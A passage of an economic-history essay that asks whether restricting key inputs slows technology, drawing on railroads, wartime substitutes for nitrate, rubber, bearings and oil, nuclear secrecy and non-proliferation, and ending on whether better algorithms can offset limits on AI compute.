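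Fogel measured the loss from going without railroads by what he called the social saving, the extra cost of moving the same goods by the next-best means. He took the farm goods that Americans shipped over long distances in 1890 and compared the actual cost with the cost of moving them between the same places by water and wagon. He expected the result to exaggerate the loss, because people without railroads would have traded differently, for instance by farming closer to the water and shipping less.

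Fogel estimated in his 1964 book that railroads saved the equivalent of 0.6% of gross national product (GNP) on the long routes from the Midwest to the East and South. This included the costs of lost cargoes, slower journeys and frozen canals that shippers would have faced without railroads. Railroads saved another 2.1% on the shorter journeys from farms to the big Midwestern markets, where the alternative was often an expensive wagon. Reviewing the book, the economic historian Davis summarized its conclusion as being that, without railroads, Americans would have reached the income per head of 1 January 1890 by 31 March 1890.

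A delay of three months seems too short for a loss of 2.7%. Income per head was growing at a little under 2% a year, so the whole loss is closer to a year and a half of growth. Three months fits only the loss from long-distance trade. Either delay is small for an invention that historians had called indispensable.

Fogel had to assume, crudely, that farmland more than 40 miles from navigable water would be worthless without railroads, and this loss made up nearly half of his total. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, measured the effect on land directly. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and from these routes each county's market access, which is high when a county can trade cheaply with many people. A new line changes market access far from its tracks, so the measure picks up effects that comparing counties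 with and without a railroad would miss. They estimated how much farmland values rose with market access as the network grew between 1870 and 1890. They then removed the railroads from the 1890 map and calculated that farmland would have been worth 60% less.

That is an annual loss of 3.2% of GNP, only slightly more than Fogel's figure. But the method could not have produced a much larger figure, because the rent on all the farmland in the country came to only 5.35% of GNP. The estimates for substitutes weaken Fogel's case more. He thought new canals could have made up 30% of the loss on local transport. In an earlier version of their paper, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) estimated that his canals would have made up only 13% of the loss in land value, and better country roads about 20%.

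Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, applied the same method to manufacturing and found a far larger loss, mainly because they dropped the earlier studies' assumption that the last dollar a business spends on labour and materials produces exactly a dollar's worth of goods. In the manufacturing census, spending on inputs averaged only 80% of revenue. Suppose a mill uses $80 of inputs to make $100 of cloth, and higher freight rates make it halve its output. The country saves $40 of inputs but loses $50 of cloth, so it is $10 worse off, before counting the higher freight bill on goods that are still shipped. Fogel's social saving leaves out that $10. He had thought his figure was an upper limit because people would adjust by shipping less, but that adjustment adds a loss of its own if the goods they stop making are worth more than they cost to make.

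The loss from removing railroads depends on how many people would have lived in America without them. With the population held at its 1890 level, Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that national productivity, meaning the value of output less the cost of inputs, would have been 5.5% lower, in addition to Fogel's 2.7%. Together, these losses equal a little under four years of growth. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also considered a case in which the population shrinks until the remaining workers are as well off as they had been with railroads. The population then falls by two-thirds and productivity by 26.7%, or roughly 12 years of growth. They think the truth lies between the two cases. The larger figure certainly overstates what the world would have lost, since most of the missing Americans would have been working somewhere else.

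Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculate that canals would have recovered only 12% of the loss from having no railroads, in line with Donaldson and Hornbeck's finding. Doubling the railroads' freight rates would have caused a loss of 8.7%, about a third of the loss from having no railroads. Americans in 1890 would have lost 2.6% if they had had only the railroads of 1880, and 9.9% if they had had only those of 1870. So a restraint that makes an input more expensive, or stops its supply from growing, does much less harm at first than one that removes it, though the harm from a freeze grows the longer it lasts.

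None of these calculations accounts for what people might have invented without railroads. In sixty years, engineers might have designed better canal boats or developed the motor truck sooner. Donaldson and Hornbeck doubt that railroads did much to hold back better roads, and perhaps even trucks, because most of the benefit of improving roads was available even with railroads. This evidence is indirect, since we can't observe the same century without railroads.

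### Nitrate from air and rubber from oil

Before the First World War, farmers and makers of explosives relied on nitrate from the deserts of northern Chile, and Germany was the largest buyer. The British blockade cut off Germany's supply in 1914. By then German chemists had partly developed a replacement. Fritz Haber had shown in 1909 that he could make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, and in 1913 a team under Carl Bosch at the chemical company BASF opened the first factory to use his method, at Oppau.

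But the army needed nitric acid, and BASF did not convert ammonia into nitrate on a large scale until 1915. Its second, bigger plant, at Leuna, started up in 1917. In the meantime Germany relied on stocks, including nitrate that its army had seized at Antwerp, on ammonia from coke ovens, and on an older process that used a lot of electricity. The army took nitrogen that farmers would otherwise have put on their fields, and harvests fell.

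The Haber–Bosch process was invented before the First World War, though people often cite it as an invention that the war forced into existence. The war made Germany expand production further and faster than any company would have chosen to. If the blockade had come in 1904, BASF would have had no process to expand, and Germany would probably have run short of explosives.

The American rubber programme followed a similar course. In early 1942 Japan captured Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and the United States lost about nine-tenths of its natural rubber supply. It had a stock of roughly half a million tons, less than a year's use, and almost no capacity to make synthetic rubber for tyres. But German chemists had worked out around 1930 how to make it from butadiene and styrene, and American companies knew the method. The United States also had plenty of oil and grain alcohol, either of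 which can be used to make butadiene.

The government spent about $700 million on some fifty synthetic rubber plants and got rival companies to share their patents. It also rationed petrol nationwide, mainly to save tyres. By 1944 the plants were making more than 700,000 tons a year, about as much rubber as the country had used annually before the war. Heavy truck tyres still needed some natural rubber, but two years after losing nearly all of its supply, which its army could not do without, the country had replaced most of it.

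### Ball bearings and oil under the bombers

In 1943 Allied planners looked for inputs whose loss would cripple German industry, and they chose ball bearings as one target. Every aircraft and tank contained them, and the area around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's supply. American bombers attacked on 17 August, and output there in September was 35% of its earlier level. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second large raid in October and did not return for four months.

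After the war, the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, which examined German factory records and questioned officials, found no evidence that the attacks on bearing factories had any measurable effect on essential war production. The Germans had large stocks of bearings. They put one official in charge, with unlimited priority for men and materials, and he dispersed the industry to safer places. The bombs had wrecked the buildings but done much less harm to the machine tools inside. Engineers also redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing. By the autumn of 1944, output had returned to its level before the raids.

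Sweden also helped. Golson's *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going* found that the Swedish industry provided about 58% of Germany's ball bearings, but this famous figure includes what its subsidiaries made inside Germany, some of it in Schweinfurt. Direct exports from Sweden were only about 10% of German supplies.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why the planners had been wrong, and the economic historian Mark Harrison summarises his explanation in a VoxEU column. The planners had assumed that production required fixed quantities of each input, so that Germany could not build tanks without ball bearings. But German manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings would do. Once they stopped, a much smaller supply was enough for the uses that needed them. Olson concluded that it is a mistake to call a good essential, because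 only some of its uses are.

He made the same argument about British food. Before the war, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of the calories its people ate. By 1942 German submarines and the shortage of shipping had cut food imports to about half their rate in the war's first months, and British farmers made up only part of the difference. Yet calories per person hardly changed, and death rates among children and civilian adults were lower in 1942 than in 1939. A rich country feeds grain to animals and eats a lot of meat and butter, so it can give up a lot before anyone starves. Harrison adds that poorer countries which had grown nearly all their own food sometimes failed to feed themselves, because they had fewer luxuries to give up.

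The attack on oil went differently. Germany had little crude oil of its own, and its aviation fuel came entirely from synthetic plants, most of which made it from coal. These plants were producing 316,000 tons of fuel a month when the bombing began in May 1944, but only 17,000 by September. Output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The Germans again appointed an official with absolute priority, and he put up to 350,000 men to work on repairs and new underground sites. But the plants were too large and interconnected to split up and hide.

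Repair crews worked quickly. Leuna, which BASF had built in the previous war to make ammonia, had become the largest of the synthetic oil plants. Bombers put it out of action on 12 May, and several thousand men had part of it running again in about ten days. The bombers returned on 28 May, and the plant restarted on 3 June. After raids on 7 and 20 July it was working again within three days, but two more at the end of that month closed it, and further attacks kept it closed until the middle of October. Over a year of 22 attacks, Leuna averaged 9% of its capacity. Germany used up its fuel stocks in about six months. For the Ardennes offensive that December, the army counted on capturing Allied fuel, and in early 1945 the Russians overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol.

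The Allies bombed Germany's oil industry more heavily than its ball-bearing industry, so the different outcomes don't prove that Germany could replace bearings but not oil. They dropped about 12,000 tons of bombs on Schweinfurt in the whole war, and more than 18,000 on Leuna alone. A former German official, apparently the armaments minister Albert Speer, told Allied interrogators that destroying the bearing industry would have stopped arms production within four months, according to a transcript published by EUCMH (2022), a military-history site. He stressed that the attacks had to come too quickly for the Germans to rebuild between them. The four-month figure is a guess by a man whose own ministry had just proved good at improvising, and Olson would have doubted it. But the four-month pause in attacks after October 1943 clearly helped the Germans, and nobody knows how the bearing industry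 would have fared if it had been bombed as Leuna was.

Building more fighters could not make up for the missing fuel. German factories delivered 3,375 fighters in September 1944, the most in any month of the war, while aviation fuel fell to 3% of its April level. The Survey never established what happened to most of those aircraft, though many were probably grounded by a lack of fuel or trained pilots. Economists would call fighters and fuel complements, with an elasticity of substitution close to zero.

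The bombing of oil plants also damaged Germany's synthetic nitrogen and rubber industries, which the Allies were hardly targeting, because several of Germany's earlier substitutes now depended on the same plants. Synthetic nitrogen production fell from 75,000 tons a month to about 20,000 over 1944. At first farmers absorbed the loss, as they had in the previous war. They had received 54% of the supply in 1943–44, and officials planned to give them 25% the next year, then nothing. By the end of 1944 there was almost no nitrogen left to divert from farming, and factories were filling shells partly with rock salt. Synthetic rubber production fell to a sixth of its wartime peak. The largest rubber plant stopped because it got its hydrogen from the oil plant at Leuna.

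The planners, who overrated an input with many substitutes, also underrated electricity, which had few. They left German power stations alone, partly because they believed the grid could cover any loss by switching electricity between regions. The Survey found that this was untrue. Electricity was short throughout the war, and German officials had feared that the Allies would notice. The planners made both mistakes even though they had good economists and a strong reason to get it right.

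The Survey judged that the attack on transport was the decisive one. As in Fogel's case, canals were an alternative to rail, and Germany's good canal system carried more than a fifth of its freight. In September 1944 bombers cut the two canals that linked the Ruhr, the main industrial region, with the north coast and central Germany. In October a bomb set off a demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne and blocked the Rhine. Railway yards were under heavy attack at the same time, so shippers could not switch between water and rail. Weekly loadings of railway wagons fell from about 900,000 in August to 214,000 in early March. The Allies had removed an input together with its next-best alternative, and output fell sharply in nearly every industry from December.

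Economic warfare took much longer than anyone had planned. Harrison and Voth compared its use against Britain and Germany and conclude that modern industrial economies were difficult targets because governments could shift the burden onto civilians. The German war economy broke down only when civilians had nothing left to give up.

### Inventions that a shortage provokes

Plain bearings and Haber's ammonia process existed before anyone needed them as substitutes. The argument that people will find a technical way round any restraint depends on a stronger claim, that scarcity leads them to invent substitutes that don't yet exist. Economists have measured this effect, called induced innovation, in a few cases where the shortage came from outside the industry and nobody could have arranged it to suit an invention already under way.

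The American Civil War is the best-known case. Before 1861, British mills bought most of their cotton from the American South. The war cut off much of that supply, and the mills turned to Indian cotton, which had shorter fibres and was full of dirt, so machines built for American cotton handled it badly. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) uses detailed records from the period to show that inventors responded with new technology suited to Indian cotton, such as better machines for cleaning it and preparing it for spinning.

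Hanlon also found that the price of Indian cotton relative to American rebounded to its pre-war level while the extra Indian supply was still arriving. Indian cotton had become so much more plentiful compared with American that it should have stayed relatively cheap, but the new machines had made it more useful to the mills, which were willing to pay more for it. This is strong evidence that the inventions mattered commercially, which patents alone would not show, since a patent may be worthless. The inventions came too late to spare the workers. Mills closed or cut their hours, and at the worst point, in the winter of 1862–63, several hundred thousand people in the Lancashire cotton towns were living on relief.

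A more recent case involves rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, lasers and catalysts. China produced nearly all of them in 2010, when it sharply reduced exports. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, compared industries that relied heavily on rare earths with those that did not. The heavy users produced more inventions related to rare earths, which let them get more out of each kilogram, and their exports grew faster. In the paper's model of world trade, fitted to the data, the new technology offset the welfare losses that the restrictions would otherwise have caused.

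Lancashire's inventors worked on the cotton that had become plentiful, while the users of rare earths worked on the metals that had become scarce. Economic theory predicts this difference. If two inputs replace each other easily, inventors improve the plentiful one because it offers the bigger market. If nothing replaces the scarce input well, it is more profitable to find ways to use less of it. Rare earths are hard to replace, and industry learned to get the same results with less of them, but not to do without them. Fifteen years after the restrictions, when China announced new and much wider controls, the American think tank IFP (2025) reported that China still dominated both mining and processing.

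China's 2010 restriction was also mild compared with a blockade. China kept exporting rare earths, smugglers took out more, and the export quotas ended in 2015 after China lost a case at the World Trade Organization. Companies had an incentive to economise and enough material to keep working while they did so. A complete embargo would have strengthened that incentive but left them fewer samples to experiment with.

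A survey of materials provides evidence on the other side. In *On the materials basis of modern society*, Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2013) searched the scientific literature and interviewed product designers and materials scientists to find out what could replace each of 62 metals and similar elements in its main uses. None of the 62 had an excellent substitute for all its major uses. For a dozen of them, the possible substitutes were inadequate in those uses or did not seem to exist. Graedel and colleagues concluded that a higher price often won't lead to substitution, because there is nothing to switch to, and that designers would have to rethink the product.

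Designers have sometimes found substitutes for scarce materials. The Conversation's report on the survey gives two examples. When a civil war in Zaire made cobalt scarce in the 1970s, General Motors and others developed cobalt-free magnets. More recently, when rhenium ran short, General Electric developed turbine alloys that use little or none of it. A survey of known substitutes could not have included either before it was discovered. Similarly, a survey in 1860 would have correctly rated Indian cotton a poor replacement for American cotton, but would have missed the changes machine-makers were about to make.

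Such examples can overstate how easily people find substitutes, though. People write histories of synthetic rubber and cobalt-free magnets because somebody succeeded. When nobody finds a substitute, the price stays high, some product never appears or remains a luxury, and nobody writes a history of it. Lists of simultaneous discoveries are biased in the same way, because they leave out whatever nobody discovered. The survey by Graedel and colleagues avoids this bias because it covered every element on a list, including those without good substitutes. It is better evidence of how often a good substitute already exists, but it can't show how often a shortage would lead people to develop one.

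### Stocks, savings and time

Countries that lost an input lived off stocks while they built a replacement, so a great deal depended on how long the stocks would last. Let S be the stock, counted in months of normal use. Let u be the share of normal use that people cannot give up, and p the share that other sources still supply. The stock then lasts for

S / (u − p) months.

If nothing else arrives, a stock that covers eight months of normal use lasts sixteen months when people can halve their use. It lasts thirty-two if another source also provides a quarter of what they normally use. Once other sources provide as much as people still use, the stock never runs out, and this was roughly Britain's position with food. The United States came closer to running out of rubber. Its new factories took about two years to reach full scale, and its stock covered less than one year of normal use, so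 without rationing the stock would have run out before they were ready.

Germany had little room of this kind with oil. Fuel had been short since the war began, so the government had already cut most nonessential uses. Synthetic oil was itself a substitute for crude, and the next, poorer substitutes, such as wood gas, could power lorries but not aircraft. A country that has already used its easy substitutes is less able to cope with losing another input than its past success at substitution would suggest.

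Unlike nitrate and oil, AI chips are not consumed by use. A laboratory that can't buy more chips can keep using the ones it owns for years. An embargo on new chips is therefore more like leaving America with the railroads of 1880 than like taking its railroads away, and the laboratory would have longer to look for alternatives than Germany had in 1944. But if its rivals could still buy chips, it would fall further behind them each year.

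How much anyone can do with that time depends on whether an alternative is already known. German chemists in 1914 and American chemists in 1942 already knew the principles they needed. They had to build factories, which governments can speed up with money and workers. The mills that switched to Indian cotton had to wait for inventions, but these were improvements to familiar machines, and inventors could see from the broken threads and dirty fibre what needed fixing. No country in these cases had to wait for someone to discover a new principle, so the cases are poor evidence about how quickly that would happen.

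The German rubber plants of 1944 failed for a different reason. The method was proven and the workers knew it well, but the largest plant could not run without hydrogen from Leuna. A substitute protects its users only if they can make it without what they have lost. Nitrate made from the air met this condition in 1914, because it needed coal, water and steel but nothing from Chile. American rubber met it too. Better algorithms, the substitute most often proposed for AI chips, may not meet it as clearly, because researchers usually find out whether an algorithm is better by running it on chips.

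## Technologies that were delayed, confined or left undeveloped

Germany in 1914 and the United States in 1942 badly wanted a product but had lost an input they needed to make it. In other cases, people have tried to restrain the product itself. Barnett and colleagues say that such efforts fail when a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, and propose nuclear weapons as the real test. Nuclear weapons are a fair test because one bomb did as much damage to Hiroshima as hundreds of aircraft would have done with conventional bombs. People also tried to restrain these weapons at every stage, beginning with the physics research.

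### Keeping fission out of the journals

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that neutrons make uranium atoms split. If each split released enough new neutrons, these would split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might be used in a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had worried about nuclear explosives since 1933, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing until they knew whether the danger was real.

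Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the events from letters and interviews. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish a dated claim to their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to accept a majority decision. Prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support.

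Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. A mistaken news item had persuaded his team that Americans had already announced the main result. On 22 April 1939 the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). German scientists soon wrote to their government about the possibilities, and a British physicist warned his own government.

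Only Joliot's team and the one at Columbia had been measuring the neutrons released by fission, so on this point Szilard needed only one other laboratory to agree. Voluntary restraint can fail because of a single refusal, even when only two teams are involved. Even if Joliot had agreed, someone else would probably have measured the neutrons before long, because physicists everywhere knew about fission.

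A second attempt to keep fission research secret, in 1940, went better. Columbia physicists had found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down and keep a chain reaction going. Fermi lost his temper at the suggestion that he should hide this, but kept it quiet when a senior colleague asked. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that neutrons would turn common uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, whose atoms would also split. He had not realised that he was describing the easiest way to make a bomb. That June the physicist Gregory Breit began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee was censoring fission papers across the United States without government help.

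The result for carbon mattered most. German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption themselves later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it was too high, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That seems to overstate what secrecy achieved, because Germany spent far less than the United States, and a working reactor would still have left it far from a bomb. Secrecy also drew attention to the American work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

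Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal, and partly because France was falling to the German army as he wrote his letters. Secrecy may work for a few years when few people have the knowledge and they fear the same enemy.

### Several routes to the bomb, one kind of material

Once the American government decided to build an atomic bomb, it pursued several methods at once so that no single failure could stop it. According to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, the options by early 1942 were to make plutonium in a reactor or to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, from the common form. Engineers had three methods of separation: gaseous diffusion, electromagnets and centrifuges. In May, reviewers could not pick a favourite among the four methods. Gosling, in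 the project's official history, explains that they recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible because money was plentiful and the war might depend on the outcome.

General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project in September, soon dropped the centrifuge. The project cost more than $2 billion. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, so the United States would still have had a bomb in August 1945 if one route had failed. The bomb was overdetermined in the sense that it did not depend on any single method of making the explosive.

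But the bomb was not overdetermined with respect to the explosive itself, or to the uranium ore from which both kinds of explosive came. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 plan for international control by American officials and scientists, started from the fact that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could also yield an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The report argued that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. It proposed that an international agency own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium.

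The superpowers never agreed to this, and ore turned out to be hard to control anyway, because the Soviet Union soon found enough in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe it occupied. Enriched uranium and plutonium are much harder to get. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making them as the most difficult step in building a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, therefore keeps accounts of these materials. Its unit is the approximate amount that might be enough for one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). People who want to control AI chips often have this precedent in mind.

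Engineers returned to the centrifuge after the war and improved it. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that nearly every state can now build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold. Nextgov (2014) reported Kemp's finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Centrifuges are also very hard to detect.

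Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, so these materials are as much a chokepoint as they were in 1945. But outsiders can control a chokepoint only while they can keep others from making the input themselves. Enriching uranium took enormous factories in the 1940s, while a modern centrifuge plant could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

### The countries that stayed out

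President Kennedy told a news conference in March 1963 that he was "haunted" by the thought that the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, and seven in 1975. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine today.

Kennedy was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which listed eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973. China and Israel did so by then, India and South Africa did so later, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never have. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed decades of such forecasts and found that most were too pessimistic. In one important exception, an American intelligence report of 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within months.

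Kennedy's forecast was also conditional on the failure of talks on a nuclear test ban, which he was arguing for. Governments signed a partial test ban that August and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, so these treaties and other policies may partly explain the gap between his forecast and the outcome.

A shortage of material explains only some of that gap. Japan and Germany have enriched uranium for power stations for decades without building a bomb, while Pakistan and North Korea, which are far poorer, have built one. Carl Robichaud, a specialist in nuclear policy, argues in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. The superpowers made a bomb less useful to their allies by protecting those who gave up nuclear ambitions, and harder to build by tightening the rules on nuclear exports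 after India's test in 1974. Countries that went ahead risked sanctions or military attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, give much the same explanation and add that some leaders wanted the bomb for national prestige, which a promise of protection does not provide.

Controls on nuclear material probably helped most by making weapons programmes slow and visible, which gave other governments time to make threats and offers. The centrifuges Kemp describes make programmes harder to slow down and detect, and he concludes that policy may have to focus on why states want the bomb.

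Barnett and colleagues instead see this history as a failure of restraint, because many countries built nuclear weapons and kept stockpiling them despite international efforts. Restraint did fail to prevent the invention of the weapons and the growth of large arsenals, which still hold some 12,000 warheads. But they also claim that we cannot forgo such a technology entirely, and dozens of countries that could have built the bomb have gone without it for more than half a century. They could answer that their theory allows for restraint where a technology has substitutes, and that an ally's bomb is a good substitute for one's own. I think this is the main reason West Germany and Japan did not build the bomb. Yet the United States deliberately provided that substitute, so policy partly determines whether a technology has one.

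The protection has to remain believable. Brewer and colleagues warned in 2020 that allies were losing confidence in the United States, and DW reported in 2026 that more governments were again relying on nuclear weapons for defence. Sweden, which was on McNamara's list, has drastically changed its nuclear policy since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Non-proliferation also provides little evidence about whether the first builder can be stopped, because all these measures came after the United States had the bomb and confined a technology that already existed.

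### Machines, ciphers and clones

Britain's controls on machinery began in the eighteenth century, earlier than Barnett and colleagues date them. Parliament made it an offence to entice skilled workers abroad in 1718 and banned exports of textile machinery in 1774. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to America having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented the originals. Some of that delay would have occurred without any ban, because America had few mechanics and little capital. Britain let its workers leave freely from 1824 and repealed the export ban in 1843. By then thousands of people knew how the machines worked, and a foreign industry needed only a few of them. A ban of this kind can work only if the knowledge is hard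 to take abroad or is of little use without something that stays behind.

American controls on encryption were even harder to enforce because software is easy to copy. The government restricted exports of strong encryption by classing it as a munition, but in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators investigated him for three years but never charged him. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials recover the keys, but hardly anyone bought it. The government dropped most of the export limits in January 2000.

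Even so, the controls affected what ordinary people used. Through much of the 1990s, American companies sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weak encryption, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one such key in eight days. Anyone determined to get strong encryption could, but most people used whatever came with their software. Restricting something that costs nothing to copy can therefore slow its general use, at least while most users depend on a few large suppliers, but it will not keep the technology from people who want it.

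Human reproductive cloning has stayed undeveloped for longer. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, and dozens of other countries have similar laws. Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Barnett and colleagues call this an apparent counterexample, but they point out that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country any competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little.

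They are probably right, and the danger of cloning makes the case an even weaker test. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few doctors would risk comparable losses with human pregnancies. People who want children also have other ways to have them. But countries refrained from human cloning without a binding worldwide treaty, and the related restraint on editing babies' genes survived a serious breach. A Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, and China imprisoned him. Restraint seems easiest where the benefit arrives slowly and anyone who breaks the rule needs a clinic, colleagues and a living child as evidence.

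### Counting what nobody built

*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) argues that we underestimate restraint because people remember failed bans and dangerous new weapons better than weapons that governments considered and dropped. Observers also assume later that an abandoned project could never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. Edward Teller, for instance, planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In England, investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

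*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) makes a similar case using technologies with obvious value. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Penicillin was delayed even though nobody was holding it back. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect in 1928, when bacterial infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. She also suspects that people who worry about AI treat any temporary delay as no delay at all.

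The penicillin case is the strongest evidence against the idea that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites, because the benefit was enormous and no good substitute existed in 1928. Many of the other examples are weaker evidence. A bomb as large as Teller's would have had no military use that smaller ones could not serve, and doctors can treat most strep A infections with penicillin. Maas says that many of his cases need further study. A list compiled by searching for restraint is no better a sample than a list of failed bans, and we can't use either to estimate how often restraint works.

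To estimate how often efforts to develop a technology end without it, we would need to count attempts as well as successes. Nuclear weapons are the closest we have to a case where this is possible. Maas estimates that governments started or considered between 31 and 38 national programmes. Ten countries have built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal, so roughly seven in ten of these efforts ended without one. That share overstates how often countries held back, because some of the programmes were little more than discussions. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that countries cannot resist a weapon this powerful.

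Maas found that countries and institutions held back on their own more easily when a project needed many years of work before it produced anything profitable, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent in AI. A partly built nuclear weapon is worth very little, but AI developers can sell each new model while they work on the next.

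## Whether better algorithms can replace computing power in AI

AI developers who can't buy more chips can still try to get better models out of the chips they have. If better algorithms can make up for any shortage of compute, a restriction on chips will only delay AI, and perhaps not for long. Researchers combine the two inputs in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

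Suppose a developer finds a training method that reaches the same performance with half the arithmetic. Algorithmic efficiency has doubled, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP now produces a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency, as this formula does, implies that a developer who loses nine-tenths of their compute can recover completely by making their algorithms ten times as efficient. In the production function described earlier, this corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Most estimates of algorithmic progress take this for granted.

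### How fast each input has grown

The training compute of notable models has grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures collected by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Developers have disclosed little about the models they have trained since 2024, but newer figures exist for related quantities. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* in autumn 2026 that new computing capacity worldwide was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. That November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

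Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by two-thirds each year. They looked only at pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text.

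Later estimates are higher. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated about 3.5 times a year. They used the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared large and small models from the same family, which had been trained in nearly the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of 38 tests on a single scale, and their main method gave about 6 times a year. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who worked on both Ho studies cited here, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, including the training that follows pretraining, was 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50.

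That range is wide because there is little data. A common method is to compare models of similar ability and see how much less compute the later ones took. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, algorithms would become 5^12, or about 244 million, times as efficient. Ho treats such results as outliers, but with so few models to compare, a handful of outliers can shift the average.

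Taken at face value, the estimates give a simple answer about a freeze on compute. If compute grows 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 13.5 times. Since the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the share of the growth rate that would survive a freeze is

ln 3 / (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 1.10 / 2.60 = 42%.

Algorithms account for 45% of AI progress if they improve 3.5-fold a year and 60% if they improve 10-fold. By this estimate, if compute stopped growing entirely, AI would advance at about half its present speed, with the remaining progress coming from algorithms.

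The calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate after compute stopped growing. They might not, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and because part of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from the growth of compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

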